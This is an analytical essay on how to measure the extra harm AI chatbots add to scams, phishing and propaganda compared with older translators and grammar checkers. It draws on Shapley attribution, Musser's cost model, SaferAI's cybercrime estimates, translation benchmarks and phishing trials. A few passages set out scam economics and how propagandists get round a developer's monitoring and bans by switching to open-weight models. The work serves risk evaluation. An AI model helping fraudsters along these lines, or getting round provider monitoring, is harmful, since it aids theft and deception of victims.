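The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires figures for both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve a risk report, but if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, but thought it odd that hacking was not among its main threats. Fraud isn't among them either, so the report shows how to present the two figures but doesn't provide them for scams.

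### Dividing harm that either tool could have caused

Harm is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them would not prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

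Most of the harm in the 10,000-message example is overdetermined, because either tool alone would bring in 40 of the 50 extra replies. The other ten require the chatbot. If the fraudster has both tools, he loses no replies by losing the translator and ten by losing the chatbot. These marginal effects add up to ten, so neither tool is credited with the remaining 40 replies, even though he would not have had them without at least one of the tools.

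A standard way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each tool's share is the average of what it adds to the result over every possible order of introducing the tools one at a time. In the example, the chatbot adds 50 replies if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, while the translator adds 40 if it comes first and none if it comes second.

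The averages are

chatbot = ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30

translator = ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20

The shares add up to 50, so each reply counts exactly once. Tools that contribute equally get equal shares, and a tool that never contributes gets nothing. The shares from two separate scams also add up to the shares from both combined. Shapley proved that no other method satisfies all four conditions.

These are attractive properties for dividing a bill. If a court or an industry fund had to compensate victims, 30 to 20 would be a defensible starting point, though it ignores what each company knew and what it did to prevent fraud. The shares are a poor guide to what a restriction would achieve:

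| Tools that refuse | Replies prevented | Shapley share of those tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 10 | 30 |
| Translator only | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

A developer who expected a refusal to prevent 30 replies would be wrong by a factor of three. The shares match the number of replies prevented only if both tools refuse, and hardly anyone would accept Google Translate refusing users on suspicion of misuse.

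The shares also depend on how the evaluator counts tools. If the fraudster can choose among three equally good translators, the chatbot comes first in only a quarter of the orders, and its share drops to ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 10 = 20, though neither the chatbot nor the fraud has changed. As the number of translators grows, the chatbot's share approaches 10, its marginal effect. If a second, equally good chatbot joins the original pair instead, each chatbot's share drops from 30 to about 18, while the two together account for about 37.

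The orders may also not deserve equal weight, since translators came many years before chatbots. Following the historical order credits the translator with 40 replies and the chatbot with ten, which also adds up to 50. A fixed baseline set just before the chatbot appeared credits the chatbot with the same ten.

### What a 2023 baseline already contains

A fixed 2023 baseline already includes Google's neural translation, DeepL and Grammarly, so it discounts plain translation and simple polishing much as the marginal-risk view does. Objecting to moving baselines therefore doesn't imply blaming chatbots for a great deal of fraud that uses plain translation. In the example, the chatbot is credited with ten replies under both views, as long as no rival chatbot counts as an existing tool.

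The term "pre-AI" can mislead, because neural translators are also AI. A 2023 baseline can mislead too, because it includes chatbots. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons assumes a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". Those models include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which could already answer a worried victim in the style of an American lawyer. Applied to scams, that baseline would give today's chatbots very little credit for wording. An evaluator who wants to know what the first chatbots added to translators and grammar checkers needs a baseline from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

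The two views differ on how to count abilities that models have gained since the baseline date. The gang with enough staff for only 40 conversations makes $2,000 with the older translator and $5,000 with a chatbot that drafts its replies. Suppose chatbots could not do this drafting until 2026. Under a moving baseline, the harm credited to the chatbot is $3,000 until a rival offers the same ability, and then it falls to zero. Under a fixed 2023 baseline, it stays at $3,000 however many rivals catch up.

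Figures measured against a fixed baseline can't be added across companies. If five developers each reported $3,000 for the same gang, the sum would be $15,000, though the gang had gained only $3,000. Anyone who wants the total has to estimate it for all the models together, and no single developer can see enough of the market to do that.

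## The view that cost and output of the whole operation should be measured

Suppose a gang of scammers switches from a free translation website to a new chat app that translates exactly as well, but does so inside the chat window. Workers no longer have to copy messages back and forth, so each can handle three conversations in the time that one used to take, and the gang might steal three times as much. An evaluator who compares only the translations will find no uplift, whether the baseline is today's tools or those of 2022.

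People who would measure the whole operation think neither baseline helps if the evaluator tests only one capability, such as translation quality. They want to know whether the model makes the fraud cheaper, faster or larger. Meta takes a similar approach in its scenario for catastrophic fraud, in which AI makes scams much cheaper or faster.

### Three times as many conversations

The gang in the 10,000-message example gets 90 replies with the older translator but has staff for only 40 conversations. Of the people it talks to, 5% pay $1,000 each, so it makes $2,000. With the app, the same staff can handle 120 conversations, so the gang sends about 3,300 more messages to get 120 replies. Six people pay, and it makes $6,000.

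This works only if nothing else gets in the way. In general,

takings = $1,000 × min(payments the gang can collect, 5% × min(replies, conversations the staff can handle))

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

| Limit other than staff | Takings with the website | Takings with the app |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| The gang has no more phone numbers, so only 90 people reply | $2,000 | $4,500 |
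| The gang's bank accounts can take only two payments before the bank closes them | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The last case resembles that of spammers around 2010, who had trouble finding banks to process their card payments. For a gang in that position, the only benefit of faster conversations is that it could employ fewer staff.

The gain could also be smaller because workers who juggle three conversations may be less convincing in each. If the share of people who pay fell from 5% to 1.7%, the gang would be back to about $2,000. Rival gangs may also be using the app on the same people, who can't lose the same savings twice. In that case, multiplying one gang's gain by the number of gangs would overstate the harm.

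### The cost of a propaganda post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a language model would save a propagandist who has to produce a very large number of short social media posts. If a worker earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. With a model, the worker reads drafts instead of writing, and gets through them α times as fast. Each draft costs c dollars in computing, and only a share p of the drafts are good enough to use. The model saves money when

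(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

Musser took wage and output figures mostly from reports on Russian operations. One of these, Cyber Front Z, offered an undercover reporter between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift.

Some round numbers near the middle of Musser's ranges show how the formula works. At $6 an hour and 15 posts an hour, a handwritten post costs 40 cents. A worker who reads drafts six times as fast gets through 90 an hour, at 6.7 cents each, and generating each draft with the model adds a cent. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs about 10 cents, a saving of 30 cents. Over ten million posts the saving is about $3 million, which is also Musser's average estimate, though the 95% interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is plausible, since by Musser's count the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had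 posted more than that on Twitter by the end of 2021.

The break-even point is the share of drafts that must be usable before the model starts to save money. It is 19% with the round numbers. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of wages, speeds and prices and got an average of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. So a model could have saved money even if most of its drafts were unusable.

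These are 2023 figures. OpenAI then charged $60 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-4, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post, and Musser allowed for costs up to ten times higher. Using today's prices would change the result little, because labour was nearly all of the cost. Even if the model were free, the average break-even point would fall only from 25% to about 20%.

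The quality of the drafts matters more. Musser thought most campaigns in 2023 would still want a person to approve each post. Models have improved a great deal since then. A campaign that trusted a model to post unsupervised would pay about a cent per post, compared with Musser's average of 44 cents for a handwritten post.

The model compares a chatbot with writing by hand, which seriously limits what it can show about translation. Suppose the propagandist could already post 45 times an hour by writing in Russian, running the text through an older translation program and fixing the worst mistakes. Each post would then cost 13 cents, and the chatbot would save 3 cents per post instead of 30, or roughly $300,000 over ten million posts instead of $3 million. Anyone measuring the cost of the whole operation therefore still has to choose a baseline.

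Musser found much the same when estimating how far a developer could raise propagandists' costs by monitoring its users. Getting round each ban takes the propagandist between half an hour and two hours of labour, which costs about $7 on average. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a developer that caught 4% of outputs would remove the incentive to use a model whose drafts are usable three times in four. But if an open-weight model is 90% as good as the monitored one, and both produce usable text more than half the time, monitoring can add at most $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because beyond that point the propagandist switches to the open-weight model.

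The estimates also cover only the cost of writing, and Musser too thinks that maintaining fake accounts often costs more. If writing were a fifth of a campaign's budget, a language model that cut writing costs by 70% would reduce the total by only 14%. But the estimates also leave out any gain in quality, such as fewer of the clumsy idioms that have helped to expose foreign propagandists.

### Looking for the expensive steps

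If one step takes up most of an attack's budget, a model that makes that step cheap could matter far more than one that improves all the others. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built Google DeepMind's method for evaluating hacking around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is a drastic drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of it.

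They compare their method to measuring inflation. They assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. They identify the costly stages of each attack, test how much a model reduces their cost, and combine the results into a score for the model. They suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person using non-AI tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and how easily it repeats the task against other targets. A basket for scams might contain phone numbers, fake profiles, an hour of conversation in the victim's language and a way to receive money.

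To check which stages were costly, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The experts assumed a typical Google security specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days to dollars at $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. On average, preparing the weapon, such as the malware, made up 36% of the cost, researching the target 19%, and delivering the weapon 8%.

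None of the 13 attacks was an ordinary scam. For phishing, Rodriguez and colleagues relied on records of past incidents and listed three bottlenecks: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. Writing the message isn't on the list, although they expect AI to make phishing emails more convincing. If they are right about the bottlenecks, a model that researches each target should worry evaluators more than one that corrects the grammar.

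But the most expensive step may not be the one that limits output. The gang may have opened its bank accounts for almost nothing, but they limit its income because they can take only two payments. Chatting to victims may be its largest expense, yet chatting faster would not bring in more money. An evaluator who ranked the steps by cost would pick the wrong one. It would be better to estimate how much output would rise if a given step became free and everything else stayed the same.

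The tests are of little help in assessing translation. They consist of 50 hacking puzzles, of which Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 11. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities. That is a reason for a whole-operation evaluation to go on to measure speed and scale.

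### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, has gone furthest in putting numbers on whole operations. Its nine cyber attack models, developed by Murray and colleagues, include one that covers phishing and payment fraud.

The criminal in that model is an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000. He researches a small company or regional bank, gains access to an inbox by phishing, finds a genuine invoice and changes the account details so the payment goes to him. Real cases include a man who diverted $470,000 by posing as a construction company employee. Better English could help with the phishing email, but the invoice is already in good English because someone else wrote it.

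Murray and colleagues found that, compared with negligible use of AI, the models of late 2025 raised expected losses more in this scenario than in any of the other eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five different security experts, and a human expert then checked for implausible values. The simulated experts attributed the increase to help with writing personalised emails, which resembles polishing, and with collecting information about targets, which does not.

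The phishing scenario also had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, but attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure or attract police attention if they attempted many more attacks. This is some evidence against assuming that a gang with triple the capacity will commit triple the fraud, though it depends on how accurate the simulated experts are.

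SaferAI published the full arithmetic for another scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The baseline is ten criminal groups that each attack 200 times a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $800,000 of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $800,000 ≈ $102 million a year

With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the number of groups rose from ten to about 12, but the middle 90% of their estimates ran from about four to 58. If nothing else changed, the annual harm could range from about $38 million to $590 million. The model also assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard and that defenders do nothing new. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

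Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) avoids such multiplication and gives its judgements in words. In January 2024 it found that attackers of every type, skilled and unskilled, were already using AI. It expected AI to help them research targets and manipulate people (social engineering), though to different degrees for different types of attacker. In a later assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, the NCSC expects that only the most capable states will be able to use AI to the full in advanced operations in the near term. It expects most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

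It also rates AI as "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. This fits the whole-operation view well. "Highly likely" means a fixed range of probability on a scale that British intelligence analysts share. It gives the probability of an increase but not its size, which could be 5% or 500%.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers use AI for much more than one step. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the users applied AI to every stage of an attack, and 67.3% used it to build tools such as malware. A test of how well Claude writes emails would have missed most of this. These users were hackers,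 though, and scammers may use AI more narrowly.

### Guesses, profits and spreadsheets

All of these estimates depend heavily on guesses. Musser's range for how fast a worker can review drafts, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the break-even point, comes from studies of programmers. SaferAI approached 43 security experts about the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. One of them, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, also relied on the opinions of fewer than twenty people for its estimate that models of the time might raise the chance of success with malware by 5–10%.

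The usual reply is that evaluators who test a single capability need the same guesses but don't state them. Someone who reports that a chatbot's emails are 10% more fluent, and concludes that the risk is low, has assumed something about how fluency affects the money an operation makes. Readers can dispute an assumption more easily when it's written down. I think this reply is right, but it is a better reason to publish the calculation than to believe the result.

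Evaluators can also replace some guesses about scams with measurements. A researcher can time volunteers as they hold conversations in a foreign language, whereas nobody can run a realistic trial of a state attacking a power grid. Phishing experiments have already measured how much AI saves on personalised emails.

Another worry is that criminals may simply keep the savings. If the gang keeps its 40 conversations and dismisses two-thirds of its workers, its profits rise but its victims lose the same amount as before. Propagandists may not want the savings at all. Musser suggests that a government office that rewards managers for the size of their staff could have a reason to avoid the technology.

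But lower costs tend to change whom a gang finds worth pursuing. Suppose a conversation costs $20 in wages and a successful one brings in $1,000. The gang loses money, on average, by talking to anyone with less than a 2% chance of paying. If the app cuts the cost to a third, about $6.70, that threshold falls to 0.67%, and people who weren't worth the trouble before become targets. Higher profits may also draw in new gangs, as Murray and colleagues note about attacks that succeed more often. Neither effect is possible where the supply of victims or payment channels is already the limit, so an evaluator should report the savings and the extra losses to victims separately.

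The hardest objection to answer is that almost any useful tool makes crime more productive. The scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places presumably saved some time. Phones, spreadsheets and electric light also help criminals, but nobody evaluates them for misuse.

Uplift is still measured against the best alternative, so ChatGPT gets almost no credit for allocating desks, which a spreadsheet does about as well. An evaluator could also ignore steps that make up a small share of the cost or don't limit the output. But phones would count under both rules, since most scams would fail without them. A large uplift therefore isn't enough to justify a restriction, and the evaluator has to weigh it against what honest users would lose.

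For translation, a fairly simple comparison could have one group of volunteers play scammers using a chatbot that translates and drafts replies, while another group uses an older translator in a separate window. Other volunteers would play the targets. The researchers would count how many conversations each group could keep going in an hour before the targets lost patience. A third group, with the same older translator built into the chat window, would show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from not having to copy and paste.

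## Whether older translators and grammar checkers were real substitutes

Online translators are nearly as good as the best chatbots in some languages and far worse in others, so volunteers playing scammers with an older translator would probably do much better in Serbian than in Icelandic. A fraudster also needs the right tone, natural idioms and quick replies, and would prefer not to copy every message between two windows.

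A fixed baseline also requires translators from 2022 or 2023, but the most recent tests use translators from 2025 or 2026. Translators have improved since the earlier period. DeepL, for example, has released a new language model, according to Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026). The tests therefore probably understate the gap between today's chatbots and the translators that fraudsters had before ChatGPT.

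### Accuracy in six languages

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition that includes both chatbots and online translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which bilingual annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The English texts included opinion columns, social media threads, an amateur story and automatic transcripts of video clips, and the organisers chose difficult ones where they could. One entrant was a popular online translator that they identify only as ONLINE-B.

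| From English into | Online translator | Best chatbot | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 90.6 | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 78.0 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 60.2 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 51.8 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 67.2 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.7 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

The best chatbot was GPT-4.1 in Egyptian Arabic and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other five languages. Different people rated each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

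In Serbian, the online translator came within four points of Gemini and beat the human translator. In Estonian, Icelandic and Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, it trailed by 19 to 28 points. Its score of 1.7 in Egyptian Arabic probably reflects the wrong variety of Arabic more than garbled text, since many systems produced the standard Arabic used in newspapers. A reader in Cairo would understand standard Arabic but would be unlikely to take it for a message from a friend. Some chatbots also did badly in Egyptian Arabic, and Mistral Medium scored only 36. In Maasai, no system did well, and the annotators gave even the human translation less than 10.

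These results are most relevant to a fraudster who writes in English and targets speakers of other languages. The Cambodian gangs needed translation into English, which the competition didn't test. The organisers also used automatic scores to choose which systems human annotators would rate, and the online translator didn't qualify in Chinese, Russian or Italian.

### Easy texts and hard ones

The gap also depends on the text. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, compared a new translation model from the AI company Cohere with Google Translate and DeepL on two sets of texts:

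| System | Easier texts from 2024 | Harder texts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 80.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepL | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Cohere's model | 80.6 | 83.6 |

On the easier texts, Google Translate, DeepL and Cohere's model score almost the same, because modern systems make few serious mistakes on them. On the harder texts, Google Translate scores far lower than the other two, while DeepL stays close to Cohere's model. DeepL scores slightly higher than Cohere's model in European languages, 82.3 to 82.0, but six points lower in Middle Eastern and Asian languages.

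Cohere tested its own product, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the harder texts. The comparison also left out models with more than a trillion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest chatbots.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected examples that people wrote to be hard for machines to translate. The examples averaged 20 words, and the project accepted only those that at least eight of ten systems failed on. On a sample of 317, bilingual raters gave Google Translate an average of 39, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 and the human translations 81. Even on these difficult examples, the best chatbot came close to a human translator, while Google Translate was not even a rough substitute for one.

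Ordinary scam messages are surely easier to translate than text with puns or ambiguous words. An older translator could probably handle "Your parcel is waiting, please pay the fee" in any major language. Weeks of flirtation or a quarrel about a missing payment would be harder, though no translation test uses such conversations.

### Tone, idiom and context

A translation can be accurate and still sound foreign. After the 2025 competition, a researcher with experience as a translator re-rated 40 of the Serbian documents and marked passages that departed from the English wording but read completely naturally. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and 0.4% in the online translator's. The online translator's score on these documents also fell from 84 to 71, so the small gap in the official Serbian results may make it look better than it was. But Claude 4 did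 worse, with 0.3% and a score of 63. As of 2025, a fraudster who switched from an online translator to a chatbot would not necessarily have sounded more natural.

Chatbots have a clearer advantage when the user can explain the situation. In one example collected by Zouhar and colleagues, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but Google Translate, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Each example comes with rules that a good translation must satisfy, and when the researchers showed the rules to a group of language models, the share of translations that passed rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules nearly stated the answer, and a fraudster who knows no Czech couldn't have written them. He could still tell a chatbot that the nurses are men, which a plain translation box doesn't let him do.

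The same problem affects anyone with a false identity. Russian past-tense verbs show the speaker's sex, unlike English ones. Kocmi and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 English product reviews in which most systems made the writer male by default when translating into Russian or Serbian. A male scammer posing as a woman could give himself away repeatedly unless he told the tool that the speaker was a woman.

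Older translators are also weaker at keeping terms consistent. When Cohere researchers supplied a glossary and asked for its terms to be used, their model used the right term 90% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepL and 38% for Google Translate. The test favours models that take written instructions, but a gang would want that ability to keep its fake investment firm's product names the same in every chat.

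### Speed and steps

Translation has been fast since the 2000s, so the slow parts are composing a reply and moving text between tools. To answer one English message in 2021, a Chinese-speaking scammer might have left the chat window three times, once to translate the message, once to translate his reply and once to check the grammar. A chatbot can do all three tasks, so he would need to leave only once.

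Speech translation has changed more than text translation. Machine Translate lists an OpenAI model that translates speech in real time. A scammer with an older translator and a grammar checker had nothing comparable for a phone call in a language he couldn't speak.

None of the translation tests measures how long a conversation takes, so they can't show whether a gang could handle 40 chats or 120. That number is the most important missing figure for people who want to measure the whole operation.

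### Better translation on eBay

Even modest improvements in translation can have large effects. In 2014, eBay introduced its own software to translate searches and item titles for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compared the change in American exports through eBay to those countries with the change in exports to countries that didn't get the new software. This difference-in-differences method controls for lasting differences between countries and seasonal swings that affect them all.

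The working paper "Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?" estimated that eBay's translation software raised exports by 17.5% to 20.9%, depending on the period. The version published in 2019 lowered the estimate to 10.9%. The increase was larger for cheap goods, items with long titles and inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if the software made listings easier to find and understand.

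Shoppers already had Microsoft's Bing Translator before eBay introduced its own system, so the study compares a better translator with an older one. Three language experts accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations of the 500 most common searches and 91.4% of the new system's. Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's software translated it as "women's clothing". Both tools worked automatically inside the site, so the rise in trade probably came from better wording rather than fewer steps. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a better translator adds nothing just because a decent one is already available.

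The result carries over best to fake online shops, whose victims, like eBay's buyers, search for goods and read titles. It carries over less well to chat scams, where the fraudster approaches the victim. eBay's buyers already wanted to buy and had some protection from the site, while a fraudster has to overcome suspicion, so 10.9% is not a good estimate of how much more a gang would steal.

### A grammar checker for job seekers

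The best evidence on polishing comes from a randomized trial on a large online job market in June and July 2021. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, assigned 480,948 new users to a profile page with or without a built-in writing checker. The checker underlined mistakes and suggested corrections and changes to tone and style. The main analysis covers the 194,700 users who completed a profile and received the site's approval.

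Without the checker, 3.1% of people found work in their first month. The checker raised that share by 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%), or about one extra hire for every 400 people who had it. It barely changed average spelling, because people without it already spelled 96.4% of words correctly, but it helped the worst spellers most. More than 80% of the users came from countries where English isn't the native language.

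People on the ordinary page could still have used a free grammar checker elsewhere and pasted in the result. Some probably did, but building one into the page made a difference. This suggests that an evaluator who counts every free tool as part of the baseline will overestimate how much people use them. Organised scammers may be more diligent than new freelancers because they write to strangers all day.

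Employers rated hires from both groups almost identically, at about 8.8 out of 10. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing mainly helps employers understand what an applicant can do, so correcting it doesn't trick them into hiring worse people. The ratings give this only limited support, because the checker accounted for only about 7% of the hires in its group. Even if employers had rated each of those hires a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.1.

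The trial shows that simple polishing can change what readers do, even with a tool from before ChatGPT. But an employer reading a profile wants to hire someone and is comparing applicants, while the target of a scam can ignore the message. Clearer writing also helps a fraudster only if the story is believable once the reader understands it. The scam most similar to the trial is one in which the fraudster poses as a freelancer.

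### When everyone can write well

Good writing can also work as a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 economic theory, a signal is informative because it is harder for some people to send than for others. If a careful letter takes a capable applicant an hour and a weak applicant a day, mostly capable applicants will write one, and employers can learn something from it. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it no longer helps employers tell capable applicants from weak ones.

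Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to measure how well each application was tailored to the job. Before chatbots, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job.

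They then simulated a market in which applications carry no signal. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market before chatbots, not from observed changes.

The two studies of job seekers are more consistent than they first appear. The 2021 checker corrected language, but applicants still had to tailor their applications themselves. Chatbots made tailoring easy as well. Older tools could likewise remove mistakes from a fraudster's message, but he still had to think of something that suited the recipient.

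An invented example shows what may happen to scams. Suppose half of the unexpected messages people receive are honest, and 90% of the honest messages are fluent, compared with 30% of the scams. A reader who knows this should give a fluent message a 75% chance of being honest and a clumsy one 12.5%. Now suppose chatbots make 90% of scams fluent.

| Average chance of honesty that readers assign | Before chatbots | Before readers notice the change | After readers adjust |
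|---|---|---|---|
| To scams | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| To honest messages | 69% | 69% | 50% |

Fraudsters gain a lot at first and then lose half of it. Honest writers lose trust because they can no longer show care by writing well. The exception is honest people who write badly. Readers used to give them a 12.5% chance of being honest and now give them 50%, like everyone else.

It is uncertain how quickly readers adjust. Employers on Freelancer.com read many applications and soon find out whether the work is good, while someone who meets a convincing scam once every few years has much less chance to learn. An experiment run soon after chatbots appeared could therefore overstate their lasting effect, and one with well-informed readers could understate the effect on everyone else. Fluency may also matter less to a few fraudsters even before readers adjust, since they may write badly on purpose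 to put off sceptics.

### Tools that nobody watches

A translator whose output matches a chatbot's may still differ in oversight. Online translation services rarely ban users for what they translate, while a chatbot provider may close a scammer's account. An open-weight model has no provider monitoring its use.

Open-weight models are now good translators. Cohere's model is open-weight but needs powerful hardware. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 scored 79.5 on the harder texts in Cohere's tests, less than two points below DeepL. According to Machine Translate, Tencent has released a 440-megabyte translation model that runs offline on a smartphone and covers 33 languages.

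Like Musser's propagandist, a fraudster who expects a ban may switch to a slightly worse tool. A chatbot's refusal to do plain translation is therefore less useful today than it would have been in 2023, and it may also prevent investigators from seeing what the gang is doing.

### Where the older tools came close

Older translators were probably close substitutes for chatbots in translating short, plain messages between major languages, such as parcel notices, payment reminders and opening lines. Grammar checkers were also fairly close substitutes for correcting the spelling and grammar of someone who already writes passable English. An evaluator should therefore attribute little of the harm from these tasks to a chatbot, even when the baseline is the tools available just before ChatGPT.

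Online translators were not close substitutes for chatbots in Icelandic, Estonian or Bhojpuri, or in dialects such as Egyptian Arabic, where they still lagged well behind in 2025. The older tools also could not keep up a false identity, tailor a message to its recipient or draft the next reply. The hypothetical fraudster who gets 90 replies with a translator and 100 with a chatbot might be realistic for a simple message in Serbian, but for Icelandic an evaluator should start with a much lower figure for the translator.

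## Whether better-written phishing emails catch more people

In a phishing test at a German university, an email written by an AI model caught no more people than one written by a human. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's security training and counted how many clicked the link. Some employees received generic phishing, where many people get the same message, and others received spear phishing, where each message is tailored to its recipient.

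| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human writer | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human writer | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing because it divides clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. All four rates in the table divide by the number of emails that arrived instead.

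The gap between the two generic emails is well within chance. Dividing it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large, gives

z = (0.0412 − 0.0375) / 0.0064 ≈ 0.6

and a result normally has to reach about 2 to count as statistically significant. If the two emails worked equally well, a gap of at least this size would still appear more than half the time.

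But the emails may not have been equally effective. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in click rate runs from 1.6 percentage points lower for the AI email to 0.9 points higher, and the upper end would mean over a fifth more clicks than the human email got. The study could not reliably detect a difference as small as the one in the 10,000-message example, where a fraudster gets 100 replies with a chatbot and 90 with an older translator.

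The conditions were also unusual. The university had told everyone to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all four rates, and its spam filter let every email through. For reasons not given in the paper, only 80% of the generic AI emails arrived, compared with 89% of the generic human ones. Dividing clicks by emails sent gives rates of 3.0% and 3.6%, and the difference could still be due to chance.

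### Two fluent emails

The two generic emails covered different topics. The human-written email asked staff to change their password for a file-sharing service and closely resembled messages from earlier training. The AI-written email invited them to take a short survey about internal communication, in both English and the local language. A dull topic could have masked any benefit from better writing, and anyone who remembered the training had reason to distrust the password email.

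Both emails were also fluent, so the study compares AI with a competent writer. It suggests that AI wording in a generic email gives little uplift to a fraudster who already writes the target's language well. To measure what a fraudster with poor German would gain, the researchers would also have had to send an email in his own clumsy German.

### The 12% and 54% figures

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with 101 people. In it, 54% of people clicked on AI-generated phishing emails, and 54% clicked on an email by human experts. In a control group that received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The 54% and 12% figures are often quoted, and they seem to show a much larger effect when the 12% is attributed to human-written phishing in general. For example, VPN Central's *2026 Spam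 and Phishing Report Reveals AI Surge* repeats a security company's claim that 54% of people click on AI-generated phishing emails, compared with 12% for "human-written phishing messages".

Some of the same researchers had run a similar test with 112 people in 2023 (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*).

| Email | Click rate, 112 people | Click rate, 101 people |
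|---|---|---|
| Control, based on a real scam | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The earlier results are ranges because only 77 of the 112 people answered a follow-up message. The lower figures count everyone, while the higher ones leave out people who neither clicked nor answered, since they may never have seen the email.

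In the later experiment, the control email offered a research workshop that cost money. The experts' email offered a place on a research project, addressed the recipient by name, supposedly came from a researcher at a top university and mentioned a deadline. The AI emails referred to each recipient's work. The offer, the apparent sender and the amount of personal detail all differed between the control and the other groups, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 12% to 54% came from better English.

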